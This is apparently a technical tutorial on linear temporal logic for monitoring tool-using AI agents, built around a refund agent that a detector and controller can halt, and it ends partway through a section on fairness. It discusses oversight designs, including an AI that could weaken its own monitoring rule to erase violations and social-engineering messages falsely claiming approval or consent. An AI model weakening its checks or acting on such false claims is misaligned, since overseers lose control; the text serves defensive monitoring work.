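# Linear temporal logic specifications for monitoring AI systems, and how proof differs from testing

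## Traces, temporal operators and three ways of checking a system

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system must behave over time. While a formula of ordinary propositional logic is true or false of a single situation, an LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of situations, so it can express requirements such as "no payment before approval" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and engineers have long used it to specify and verify software and hardware. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, for example to query a database or transfer money. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives as typical rules that a customer-service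 agent must not ship a product before the payment clears and that a finance agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation.

### The refund agent

The example below is a small variation on the $10,000 rule. An online shop runs an AI agent that reads customers' messages and pays refunds by calling a payment tool. The agent may pay refunds of up to $500 on its own, but larger refunds need staff approval. A detector reads the tool calls and flags every refund above the limit that the agent paid without approval. It sends the flags to a controller, which can halt the agent, preventing any further tool calls.

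Four atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step, are enough to describe this system:

- p: the agent pays a refund.
- v: the agent commits a violation, that is, it pays a refund above the limit without approval.
- d: an alert about a violation reaches the controller.
- h: the agent is halted.

The letters v and d are deliberately separate, since v concerns what actually happened and d concerns what the controller knows about. If a detector misses a refund, v is true but no d follows.

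Tool calls are convenient for defining propositions. In the specification language of *MENTOR* (2026), a system for constraining tool-using LLM agents, a rule writer declares a proposition by naming a tool and a condition. The proposition holds at an event exactly when the event is a call to that tool and the condition is true. For v, the tool is the payment tool and the condition is "the amount exceeds $500 and nobody has approved this refund". To pick out "this refund", the condition itself has to tie the call to a particular customer or order, since otherwise a call about somebody else can make the proposition true.

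A trace is the sequence of steps a system goes through, each described by which propositions are true at that step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats each step as simply the set of true propositions, so four propositions allow sixteen different kinds of step. Here is a trace of the refund agent on a bad afternoon:

| Step | What happens | p | v | d | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads a customer's message | – | – | – | – |
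| 1 | The agent pays a $60 refund | true | – | – | – |
| 2 | The agent pays a $900 refund without approval | true | true | – | – |
| 3 | The detector's alert reaches the controller | – | – | true | – |
| 4 | The controller halts the agent | – | – | – | true |
| 5 | The agent stays halted | – | – | – | true |

In set notation this is ∅, {p}, {p, v}, {d}, {h}, {h}.

The table has six rows, but the standard meaning of LTL is defined on infinite traces, which suit a service with no planned end. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue for keeping infinite traces even when monitoring a live system, because the finite log records only the part seen so far of a behaviour that continues. For a run that does stop, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the final state forever. Under the same convention, step 5 of the table repeats at steps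 6, 7 and so on, so the agent stays halted.

### Syntax and meaning of the operators

The grammar of LTL is short. If q is any atomic proposition, the formulas are

φ ::= q | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X is "at the next step" and U is "until". Everything else is an abbreviation. "Or" comes from "not" and "and" in the usual way, and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, which fails only when φ is true and ψ false. "Eventually", F φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always", G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: something always holds if its opposite never comes about. Many authors, among them Amjad and colleagues, write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. Some grammars list F and G as basic operators, as *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) does for its benchmark of tool-calling agents, but the choice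 adds nothing to what the logic can express.

A formula has a truth value at each step of a trace. Write σ for the trace, σᵢ for the set of propositions true at step i, and σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true at step i of σ". Then:

- σ, i ⊨ q if q is in σᵢ.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if φ and ψ are both true at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ at every step k with i ≤ k < j.
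- σ, i ⊨ F φ if σ, j ⊨ φ for some j ≥ i.
- σ, i ⊨ G φ if σ, j ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i.

The trace as a whole satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. "Eventually" and "always" both include the present step. Applied to the refund agent's trace, the clauses give these values:

| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F p | true | true | true | false | false | false |
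| G h | false | false | false | false | true | true |
| X d | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| ¬h U d | true | true | true | true | false | false |

F p is true through step 2, when the last refund happens, because it means there is a refund now or later. G h becomes true at step 4, when the halt begins, and stays true because the last row repeats. X d is true only at step 2, one step before the alert.

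The formula ¬h U d means that an alert arrives at some point and that the agent is not halted at any step before then. It holds at step 0 of the trace in the table, because the alert comes at step 3 and the agent is running at steps 0, 1 and 2. If the agent breaks no rule all day, the detector raises no alert and nobody halts anything, the formula is false of that day's trace even though nothing went wrong. This is because U is a strong until, which requires the formula on its right to become true at some point. An author who means only that no halt may come before the first alert, and none at all if no alert ever comes, needs the weak until, φ W ψ, which is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

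Most useful rules nest the operators. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, gives the example G(tool_call → X verify_output), which means that after every tool call, the agent checks the output at the next step. For the refund agent, the same pattern is G(v → X d), which requires an alert one step after every violation. The trace in the table satisfies this rule but not G(v → X h), because the halt comes two steps after the violation. Replacing X with F removes the exact timing requirement, so the trace satisfies the halt rule, G(v → F h).

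The order of nesting also matters. F G h means that from some step on, the agent stays halted. G F h means only that the agent is halted at infinitely many steps. If staff restart the agent after every halt and the controller always halts it again, G F h is true and F G h is false.

### Safety and liveness

Some LTL formulas, but not all, can be violated in a way that no later event can repair. Alpern and Schneider based two definitions on this difference, and the field still uses them. They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it.

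A safety property rules out some bad thing. Formally, every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies it. An example is G ¬v, "the agent never commits a violation". Once the agent has paid the $900 at step 2, nothing it does later can make the trace satisfy G ¬v.

A liveness property requires something good to happen, and every finite sequence of steps has some infinite continuation that satisfies it. An example is F p, "the agent eventually pays a refund". After a thousand steps without a refund, one at step 1,001 would still make the formula true. The continuation doesn't have to be one the actual system could produce, so F p is a liveness property even if the agent has halted and will never pay a refund.

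Alpern and Schneider point out that the good thing may be an endless series of events, such as making progress again and again, whereas a bad thing always occurs at an identifiable point. They also note that many properties belong to neither class. For example, the until formula ¬h U d combines the safety property "no halt comes before the first alert" with the liveness property "an alert eventually arrives". Their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful in practice because the two parts are proved differently. For safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For liveness, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever, so the good thing must eventually happen.

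### Model checking, runtime monitoring and testing

Finding out whether an agent satisfies a formula requires comparing the formula with the agent's behaviour. The three common ways of doing this differ in which traces they examine.

Model checking examines all the traces of a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For the refund agent, the model might be a diagram with states such as "waiting for a message", "waiting for approval", "paying" and "halted", and arrows for the steps that can follow each. A model checker searches the model automatically and either proves the formula for every trace or returns a trace that breaks it. Even a small diagram with a loop can have infinitely many traces, each infinitely long, so nobody could get this result by running the system and watching it. Leucker concludes in *On combinations of static and dynamic analysis*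 that model checking is necessarily a static technique, one that works on a description instead of a running program. The result therefore applies to the description, and Leucker and Schallhart (2008) remark in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that the implementation may behave slightly differently from the model.

Runtime monitoring examines a single trace as it happens. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. For the refund agent, this would be a small program that receives the propositions step by step, and for G ¬v it would report a violation at step 2. It can also check a stored log afterwards. Neither use needs a model, so the method also works for what Bollig calls black-box systems, which have no reliable model. The monitor solves an easier problem than the model checker, since it decides only whether this one trace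 is permitted, not whether every trace of a model is. It therefore gives no information about any other trace. Even for the current trace, the verdict may have to stay open, because the log so far can be compatible with both keeping and breaking the rule. A monitor in this sense only detects violations, and in the example the controller is responsible for halting the agent.

Testing examines some chosen traces of the real system. A tester might write a few hundred customer messages, including one from an angry customer who claims that a manager has already agreed to a $900 refund, send them to the agent with a dummy payment tool attached, and compare what the agent does with what it should do. The University of Lübeck's course description for *Runtime Verification and Testing* defines testing as examining a subset of a program's behaviours. A classical test suite is a finite set of inputs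 paired with expected outputs. In another variant, the suite contains only inputs, and a separate program called an oracle judges the outputs. An LTL monitor can serve as the oracle, which is why Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring as a passive form of testing. The main difference is that testers put effort into choosing inputs, whereas people who build monitors take whatever inputs arrive.

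### Why a language model makes model checking hard

Most of the refund system is ordinary software, and an engineer can list the states of the approval queue, the payment tool and the controller. Alamdari and colleagues represent the LLM, by contrast, as a black box whose next output depends on the entire history of inputs and outputs, and they observe that its outputs are unstructured natural language and non-deterministic. The same message may lead to a $60 refund in one run and a polite request for the order number in the next, so the engineer cannot write a single next step into the model of the system. For many outputs, somebody also has to interpret the text before it is clear which propositions are true, for example to decide whether "I have checked with my manager" counts as an approval.

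The number of possible outputs is another obstacle. According to Dantas and colleagues, an LLM chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. A 50-token reply therefore has 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible versions, too many for any search to cover. Their survey reports that current verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One tool checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes before deployment, but an agent that plans as it goes has no fixed graph to check in advance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also describes static verification of a whole system containing an LLM as currently impractical, and recommends runtime verification as a complement.

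We can still model-check much of the system by leaving the text out. The model then assumes that the LLM may make any available tool call at any step, an approach that Dantas and colleagues report from an existing verifier. For the refund agent, four options per step might be enough: no payment, a payment within the limit, a large payment with approval, and a large payment without it. This model is small enough to search. But it includes traces in which the agent pays $900 without approval, so G ¬v fails, and traces in which the agent never pays anybody, so F p fails too. Bollig warns that such an abstraction may also contain traces that could never occur in reality, in which case a failed check may be a false alarm. The model can still be used to prove properties of the software around the LLM, for instance that the controller halts the agent after every alert, whatever the LLM does.

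## Writing "a violation leads to a halt" as a formula

The halt rule, G(v → F h), is easiest to read from the inside out. F h requires a halt now or later, v → F h requires it only if there is a violation at the present step, and G applies this to every step. Over a trace σ, the rule is:

for every i with v ∈ σᵢ, there is some j ≥ i with h ∈ σⱼ.

The refund agent's trace satisfies the rule because its only violation, at i = 2, is followed by a halt at j = 4. A trace breaks the rule exactly when it contains a violation with no halt at that step or any later one.

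Formulas that look similar can mean different things. Without the G, v → F h applies only to step 0, so it doesn't cover the violation at step 2. F v → F h reads like "if there is a violation, there is a halt", but a trace satisfies it even if the agent halts at step 1, restarts, and commits a violation at step 5 with no later halt. G(v ∧ F h) requires the agent to commit a violation at every step.

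A formula of the form G(φ → F ψ) is a response property. TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems, has an operator for it, so the halt rule can be written v ~> h, read "v leads to h". According to the *Temporal Properties* chapter of Learn TLA+, an online guide to the language, each new occurrence of the left side requires the right side to hold again, in the same state or a later one. Response properties are transitive, so if v leads to d and d leads to h, then v leads to h. The halt rule therefore follows from a rule about the detector, G(v → F d), and a rule about the controller, G(d → F h). Proving only the controller's rule does not establish that a halt follows a refund the detector misses.

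### Why the halt rule is not strictly an invariant

An invariant in the strict sense is a condition on single states that holds in every reachable state. An example is "a halted agent pays no refunds", G ¬(h ∧ p), which one can check by looking at each step in isolation. One cannot check the halt rule this way, because whether the step {p, v} leads to a violation of the rule depends on what comes later.

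Some rules that are not invariants are still safety properties. Learn TLA+ gives the example of a pool of servers. "At every moment, some server is online" is an invariant. "Some particular server is online at every moment" is a safety property but not an invariant, because no single state violates it. A violation requires each server to be offline at some point. The halt rule is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, not a safety property, because any finite sequence of steps can continue with a halt.

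People still call the formula an invariant because its outermost operator is G, and G in front of a condition without temporal operators does express an invariant. They may also mean only that the rule applies throughout the run. The difference matters for checking the rule, because TLC, the model checker for TLA+, takes significantly longer to check liveness properties than safety properties. The proof also needs a fairness assumption, because a controller that may stop working at any moment might never halt anything.

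### What the rule permits, and stricter versions

The halt rule is weaker than most people would expect from the words "every violation leads to a halt". Each trace below satisfies it. The proposition r, which means that staff permission to restart the agent is in force, is false throughout.

| Behaviour | Trace | Formula that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The halt comes a million steps later | {p, v}, ∅, ∅, …, {h}, {h}, … | G(v → F≤k h) |
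| Two more violations come first, and one halt answers all three | {p, v}, {p, v}, {p, v}, {h}, {h}, … | G(v → X(¬p U h)) |
| The agent restarts straight after the halt | {p, v}, {h}, ∅, {p}, ∅, … | G(h → (h W r)) |
| No violation ever occurs | {p}, ∅, ∅, … | None |

The bounded halt rule, G(v → F≤k h), sets a deadline of k steps. It is still an LTL formula, because F≤k h is short for h ∨ X h ∨ X X h and so on, up to k uses of X. The refund agent's trace satisfies it for k = 2 but not for k = 1. The deadline also turns the rule into a safety property, because once k steps have passed after a violation without a halt, no later event can make the trace satisfy the rule. An engineer can turn the rule into an invariant by adding a counter to the model that records the age of the oldest unanswered violation, and requiring that age to stay below k.

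An agent may make twenty tool calls in one minute and none in the next hour, so counting steps is a poor way to measure time. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches intervals of clock time to the operators, so "halted within 30 seconds" becomes G(v → F[0,30] h). *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) uses bounded responses of this form to require a documented intervention within a fixed window after a clinical alarm. Every such formula has a horizon, the length of time after which its truth at a given step is settled, which is 30 seconds in the halting example.

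A deadline does not prevent more payments before the halt. The formula G(v → X(¬p U h)) does, by allowing no refund from the step after the violation until the agent is halted. The X is necessary because a violation is itself a payment, which would make ¬p U h false at the step where the violation occurs. Since the next violation would also be a payment, it cannot come before the halt, and each violation gets a halt of its own. The strong until guarantees that the halt comes eventually but sets no deadline, so a careful author would combine the two rules:

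G(v → (F≤k h ∧ X(¬p U h))).

The trace in the running example satisfies this formula for k = 2, but partly by luck, because the alert reaches the controller only at step 3, too late to prevent a payment at that step. To guarantee the rule, an engineer would have to make the payment tool wait for the detector to check one refund before it accepts the next.

The formula G(h → (h W r)) keeps a halted agent halted until staff permit a restart, where h means the agent is halted and r means staff have given permission. It uses weak until (W) because U would require staff to give permission eventually, and they may prefer to retire the agent. Once permission is given, r needs to stay true until the agent is running. If r were true only at the moment somebody clicks "approve" and the restart took three more steps, the agent would still be halted at the step after the click, and the formula would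 require a second approval before the agent could run.

No formula fixes the problem in the last row of the table. A run without violations satisfies the halt rule and the two stricter rules that begin with v vacuously, meaning it never tests them. Adding F v would exclude such runs but would also require the agent to misbehave. The remedy is a separate check that violations can occur. One can ask a model checker to prove G ¬v for a model and expect the proof to fail, or plant a $900 refund in a test and see whether a halt follows.

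In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) score C-Trace, their monitor for data-protection rules, with a test program that records whether the monitor blocked a violating action, the agent declined on its own, the violation got through, or nobody attempted one. Only the first and third outcomes show how the monitor responds to a violation.

### Requiring an approval before a large refund

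The halt rule starts from a violation and requires something afterwards. The shop also has a rule that starts from a payment and requires something beforehand: no large refund without an earlier approval. Let b mean that the agent pays a refund above $500 and a that staff give an approval. The weak until can express the rule as ¬b W a, "no large refund before the first approval", but a past-time operator makes it easier to read. O φ, "once φ", is defined by

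σ, i ⊨ O φ if σ, j ⊨ φ for some j ≤ i.

The rule is then G(b → O a), which holds on exactly the same traces. Both formulas are instances of the precedence pattern. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces policies written for AI agents' skills, has operators for "at some earlier point" and "at some later point", so its rules can use either direction. The past-time form is convenient for enforcement because everything it depends on has already happened when the agent requests the payment, so a program can evaluate b → O a before releasing the money.

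An approval given last year would still satisfy this rule. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, adds time limits in a similar rule for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may apply a destructive fix only if an approval came within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three:

remediate → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint).

He varied the age of the approval from one to eight steps and that of the checkpoint from one to five. In all 35 cases, the monitor permitted the fix exactly when both ages were within their limits. Both ages are measured in the monitor's own steps, one for each tool request held for a decision and one for each successful completion. The rule's meaning therefore depends on how the event stream is filtered. If somebody reconfigures the monitor to ignore diagnostic calls, an approval seven steps old may become five steps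 old even though the same events occurred.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from completed actions. Suppose a monitor checks G ¬u, where u means that the agent requests something without approval. The first such request makes the formula permanently false, even if the monitor blocks it. A monitor that blocks requests whenever the formula is false would then reject every later request, including approved ones. That may suit an operator who wants the agent stopped after one offence. Ferrando's monitor instead evaluates only the guard for the current request, so an agent refused once can get approval and try again. In the refund example, a blocked attempt to pay $900 is not a violation, because v means that the agent actually paid.

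### Binding the approval to one refund

A more serious weakness of G(b → O a) is that the propositions a and b don't specify which order they concern. If staff approve a $900 refund for order 17 and the agent then pays $2,000 on order 23, the formula is still true, because an approval came earlier.

With two orders, one could write a₁₇, b₁₇, a₂₃ and b₂₃ and state the rule twice. A shop that receives new orders every day has no finite list to write down. First-order temporal logic solves the problem by letting events carry data and letting formulas quantify over it. If pay(x, y) means that the agent pays y dollars on order x, and approve(x, y) that staff approve this payment, the rule becomes

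G ∀x ∀y ((pay(x, y) ∧ y > 500) → O approve(x, y)).

The payment on order 23 now breaks the rule, and so does a payment of $1,900 on order 17, but paying the approved $900 twice does not. Making each approval valid for only one payment takes two more past-time operators. Y φ means "φ was true at the previous step", and φ S ψ means "ψ was true at some point and φ has been true ever since". The right side of the implication then becomes Y(¬pay(x, y) S approve(x, y)), which requires an approval not yet used for an earlier payment.

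The data-protection rules of Kahani and colleagues have the same structure. Their running example is a shopping agent that can issue refunds and send marketing emails. Whenever the agent processes personal data for some purpose, an earlier event must record consent for that same purpose, unless the policy exempts it. In one attack, a customer writes that he agreed to marketing yesterday, and the agent tries to send a marketing email. The monitor blocks it because only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event. Another rule states that after a person requests erasure, no later event may mention that person. The team also wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which combines quantifiers with time limits, for the existing monitoring tool MonPoly. MonPoly gave the same result as their own program on every event.

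The choice of logic limits the choice of tools. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that, on eighteen simulated medical-evacuation traces, the full rules flagged violations at six points in time. Checking only the part of the rules without time limits found five of the six. The tool DejaVu can check that part, but the time limits require its timed extension or an engine such as MonPoly.

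Ferrando keeps cases separate without quantifiers by running one copy of a propositional monitor for each incident and sending each copy only the events about that incident. In his test of eight reporting requests, this setup blocked the six unsafe ones and permitted the two safe ones. When he removed the incident identifiers from the same events, an approval for incident A allowed a report about incident B.

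### What LTL cannot express

LTL can limit a count to a fixed number, as in "at most three violations ever". It cannot express a rule such as "at no point have more than 1% of refunds been violations", because that requires counting without an upper limit. Temporal logics with aggregation operators, which count or sum events over a window, can express such rates.

Probability is out of reach for a different reason. A requirement such as "the controller halts the agent in time with probability 99%" concerns the distribution of traces the system can produce, not any one trace. Dantas and colleagues name probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as the usual choice for such requirements. In PCTL, P≥p[φ] means that φ holds with probability at least p, so a probabilistic halt rule would be

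P≥1[G(v → P≥0.99[F≤5 h])].

PCTL extends computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the different futures open to a system at each state. CTL can express "whatever has happened so far, it is still possible to halt the agent", written AG EF h. LTL has no equivalent, because its formulas describe single traces, and a trace doesn't show what else could have happened.

A third limit is that rules about free text depend on interpreting it correctly. "The agent never promises a refund it cannot pay" is simple to write as G ¬m, but the formula is useful only if some procedure can decide from a message whether m is true. Ferrando tested the consequences with two monitors on 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. A temporal monitor received true-or-false propositions, and an ordinary program inspected the destination and text of outgoing reports. The temporal monitor alone let through two unsafe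 requests, one to send a report to an unapproved destination and one to send a report containing a secret that an input proposition had wrongly marked as harmless. The program alone also let two through, because it had no information about approvals. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. The program detected secrets by searching for one fixed string, so the result shows how the monitors complement each other but is little evidence about detecting secrets in general.

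### Turning written policies into formulas

Companies write their policies in prose, and somebody has to translate them. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, give most of this job to an LLM. Their system, ShieldAgent, guards web agents by checking each action against rules taken from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. The extraction works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the document into separate policies, recording for each its definitions, scope, exact wording and source.
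2. GPT-4o turns each policy into rules. A rule consists of a set of propositions, a description in English, a formula that the paper calls LTL, and a label for whether it constrains an action or describes a fact about the system.
3. GPT-4o rewrites vague rules so that an observer can decide each proposition. A score based on how closely a proposition resembles the others helps to select the vaguest rules first.
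4. GPT-4o merges redundant propositions and rules. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until nothing changes or the budget runs out.
5. Human experts may review the result, but the procedure does not require it.

Chen and colleagues group the finished rules by action and learn a weight for each rule instead of treating it as a strict prohibition, partly because some rules may be wrong. ShieldAgent then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, and permits the action if the difference clears a threshold.

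On the team's own benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. GPT-4o, given the whole policy in a prompt, identified 31.5%. These figures measure how well the guard applies its rules. Chen and colleagues do not report how many formulas match the policies they came from, and their examples are a reason to check. One published rule is that if the data is confidential and the user is not authorised, the agent does not delete it. This is a sensible condition for a single step, but none of the sample rules, including this one, contains a temporal operator or resembles the halt rule or the approval rule.

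The prompt that asks GPT-4o for formulas also contains an error. It translates "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need) → access_personal_data.

The arrow in this formula is backwards, so the formula requires access to the data whenever a user is authorised and has a legitimate need, and it permits access by everyone else. The correct version has access_personal_data on the left. The same mistake in the refund rule would require the agent to pay every refund that staff approve and allow it to pay refunds without approval. Even a correct formula can mean different things in different tools. ShieldAgent's definition of φ U ψ requires φ to still hold at the step where ψ becomes true, which standard LTL does not.

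Other researchers have measured translation errors directly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Given no examples, the model got the meaning of 49 right, or 44%. One error was to read "unless" as a plain negation where the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". *LTLGuard* (2026) tested a small model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which produced valid syntax 51.4% of the time and the right meaning 31.4% of the time. With relevant examples and a tool that enforces the grammar, these figures rose to 92.8% and 67.1%. About a quarter of the improved system's formulas were still valid LTL with the wrong meaning, which a syntax checker can't detect.

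Larger and newer models do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 450 formulas, five from each model for each of 15 requirements, and judged their meaning by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for the first draft. One of their measures, pass@k, counts a requirement as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, which helps users only if they can recognise the correct one. Another measures how often a model repeats the same formula, but the repeated formula may be wrong.

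The translation therefore needs its own check, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing systems typically rely on a single LLM call that nobody validates. The more careful method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) produces policies in Cedar, an access-control language, checks them against a schema, and has a second LLM judge whether they keep the intent of the original instructions. That judge can also misread a policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses the rule language Datalog, lists errors to look for, namely omitted clauses, rules without support in the source, and misstated conditions. It also notes that enforcement cannot recover a condition the policy leaves out. A simple additional check is to write a few short traces, have someone who knows the policy mark each as allowed or forbidden,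 and evaluate the formula on them. A single trace in which an unauthorised user reads personal data would have exposed the reversed arrow.

### Revising a formula with AI help

A formula that was right at deployment may become outdated as conditions change. If a hospital ward changes its staffing, interventions may regularly arrive later than the alarm rule allows, and nobody can tell from the monitor alone whether care has become worse or the rule is out of date. An AI system could propose a new time limit, but if it could also adopt that limit, it could eliminate violations just by weakening the rule.

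Lanotte therefore treats the AI as untrusted. It can propose changes to the rule, but a separate program, the governor, decides whether to accept them. The designer fixes a protected core, which is the set of situations the rule must always cover and a response it must always require. The AI may add further triggers or response conditions and adjust the time window and success rate within preset limits. Each event is judged by the version of the rule in force when it occurred, so a later revision cannot turn an old failure into a success. Before activating a proposal, the governor tests it on events that occur after the proposal was chosen.

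The paper's title refers to what can still go wrong. If a share w of the triggers belongs to the protected core, the overall success rate is

p = w · p_core + (1 − w) · p_other,

so good results on routine cases can hide poor results on critical ones. In a simulated ward with 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of them critical, the AI proposed extending the response window from [1,3] to [1,8]. Responses met the wider window for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. A governor that looked only at the overall rate, with a 90% threshold, accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms. One that also required 90% on critical alarms never accepted it.

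The additional test is slow when critical events are rare. Under Lanotte's statistical bound, demonstrating a 90% success rate takes 928 critical cases, even if all of them succeed. If 1% of triggers are critical, collecting that many cases takes about 92,800 triggers. For the refund agent, that would mean tens of thousands of violations before anyone could relax the deadline for a halt, so a shop would do better to leave that decision to people. All of Lanotte's data are synthetic, and his guarantee covers only the cases used in the test. Extending it to events after the new rule takes effect requires assuming that the process remains stable.

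## Proving the formula for a model of the system

Model checking proves a formula by searching for a trace that violates it and finding none. If the model has finitely many states, the search can cover infinitely many infinite traces, because every trace must eventually revisit some state. Any such model that violates an LTL formula has a counterexample that follows a finite path and then repeats a loop forever, so the checker only has to look for counterexamples of this form.

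An engineer first models the system as states and transitions. The model checker then negates the formula, turns the negation into a machine called a Büchi automaton, combines the automaton with the model, and looks for a loop in the result. The halting part of the refund system is small enough for a person to do all of this by hand.

### The controller as states and transitions

The model covers only the controller and its connection to the agent. It has three variables with two values each: the agent is running or halted, an alert (d) is present or not, and a halt request is pending or not. That allows at most 2³ = 8 states. The state changes by these rules:

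- While the agent is running, it can act without causing an alert.
- While the agent is running, an alert can arrive. The controller files a halt request in the same step.
- While a request is pending, the channel can deliver it. Delivery halts the agent and clears the request.
- A halted agent stays halted.

An alert lasts for one step, and a request stays pending until its delivery. At the start, the agent is running with no alert and no request. Only four of the eight states are reachable from there:

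| State | Agent | Alert (d) | Halt request | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | running | no | none | Normal, Alert |
| Alert | running | yes | pending | Alert, Waiting, Halted |
| Waiting | running | no | pending | Alert, Waiting, Halted |
| Halted | halted | no | none | Halted |

Three of the unreachable states combine a halted agent with an alert or a pending request, and one has an alert without a request. In a real system, an alert could arrive after the halt, but the formula would still hold because F h includes the present step. The model also leaves out restarts.

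In this model, the afternoon when the refund agent went wrong is the sequence Normal, Normal, Normal, Alert, Halted, Halted. The model leaves out payments and violations because the formula to check, G(d → F h), mentions only alerts (d) and halts (h). The formula is the controller's part of the halt rule, and whether every violation causes an alert is a separate question.

### From the formula to a Büchi automaton

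The negation of G(d → F h) is F(d ∧ G ¬h), which means that at some point an alert arrives and from then on the agent is never halted. A trace of the model that satisfies the negation is a counterexample to the original formula.

A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace one step at a time. It accepts the trace if at least one possible sequence of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often. For F(d ∧ G ¬h), two states are enough. The automaton starts in Searching, where it can remain whatever it reads. When it reads a step with an alert and no halt, it may also move to Unanswered, the accepting state. It cannot return to Searching, and it can stay in Unanswered only as long as the agent is not halted. The automaton therefore accepts a trace exactly when the trace contains an alert with no halt at that step or later. If a halt answers the first alert but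 none answers the third, the automaton can stay in Searching until the third alert and then move to Unanswered.

Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give a construction that works for every LTL formula. Each state of the automaton is a set of subformulas assumed to be true at the current step. The set has to be consistent, so for every subformula ψ it contains either ψ or ¬ψ but not both. The transitions follow the meaning of the operators:

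- X ψ is in the current set exactly when ψ is in the next one.
- φ U ψ is in the current set exactly when ψ is, or when φ is and φ U ψ is also in the next set.

Under these conditions alone, the automaton could carry F h (short for true U h) from one set to the next forever without h ever coming true. An acceptance condition prevents this by requiring that, for each subformula φ U ψ, the automaton infinitely often visits a set that contains ψ or does not contain φ U ψ.

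The number of sets can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For F(d ∧ G ¬h), the construction gives eleven sets, although two states are enough. Practical tools therefore simplify the automaton. Most rules for agents are short, and the size of the model is usually a far bigger problem than the size of the formula.

### Combining the two and searching for a cycle

The checker now runs the model and the automaton side by side. A state of the combined system is a pair, such as Waiting/Unanswered. The combined system can move from one pair to another if the model can take the step and the automaton can read the state the model reaches. Six pairs are reachable:

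| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| Normal/Searching | Normal/Searching, Alert/Searching, Alert/Unanswered |
| Alert/Searching | Alert/Searching, Alert/Unanswered, Waiting/Searching, Halted/Searching |
| Waiting/Searching | Alert/Searching, Alert/Unanswered, Waiting/Searching, Halted/Searching |
| Halted/Searching | Halted/Searching |
| Alert/Unanswered | Alert/Unanswered, Waiting/Unanswered |
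| Waiting/Unanswered | Alert/Unanswered, Waiting/Unanswered |

A counterexample is a path from the start to a cycle that contains an accepting pair, since going round the cycle forever visits that pair infinitely often. The table contains one that takes two steps to reach:

Normal/Searching → Alert/Unanswered → Waiting/Unanswered → Waiting/Unanswered → …

Without the automaton's half of each state, this is the trace Normal, Alert, then Waiting forever. An alert arrives and the controller requests a halt, but the channel never delivers the request and the agent keeps acting. The model therefore does not satisfy G(d → F h).

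The agent's actions change none of the three variables, so the loop at Waiting also describes a system in which nothing happens. Läufer, Mertin and Thiruvathukal (2024), in *An Engaging Undergraduate Intro to Model Checking in Software Engineering Using TLA+*, use the same kind of failure to teach students. In their model of a microwave oven, the radiation must eventually turn off whenever it is on. TLC finds a trace in which the oven is radiating and its timer never ticks. TLA+ permits this because specifications normally allow endless stuttering steps, in which nothing changes.

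### Weak fairness and the resulting theorem

Weak fairness on delivery is the assumption that if delivery stays possible from some step on, the channel eventually delivers. As a formula, it is

F G (delivery is possible) → G F (delivery happens).

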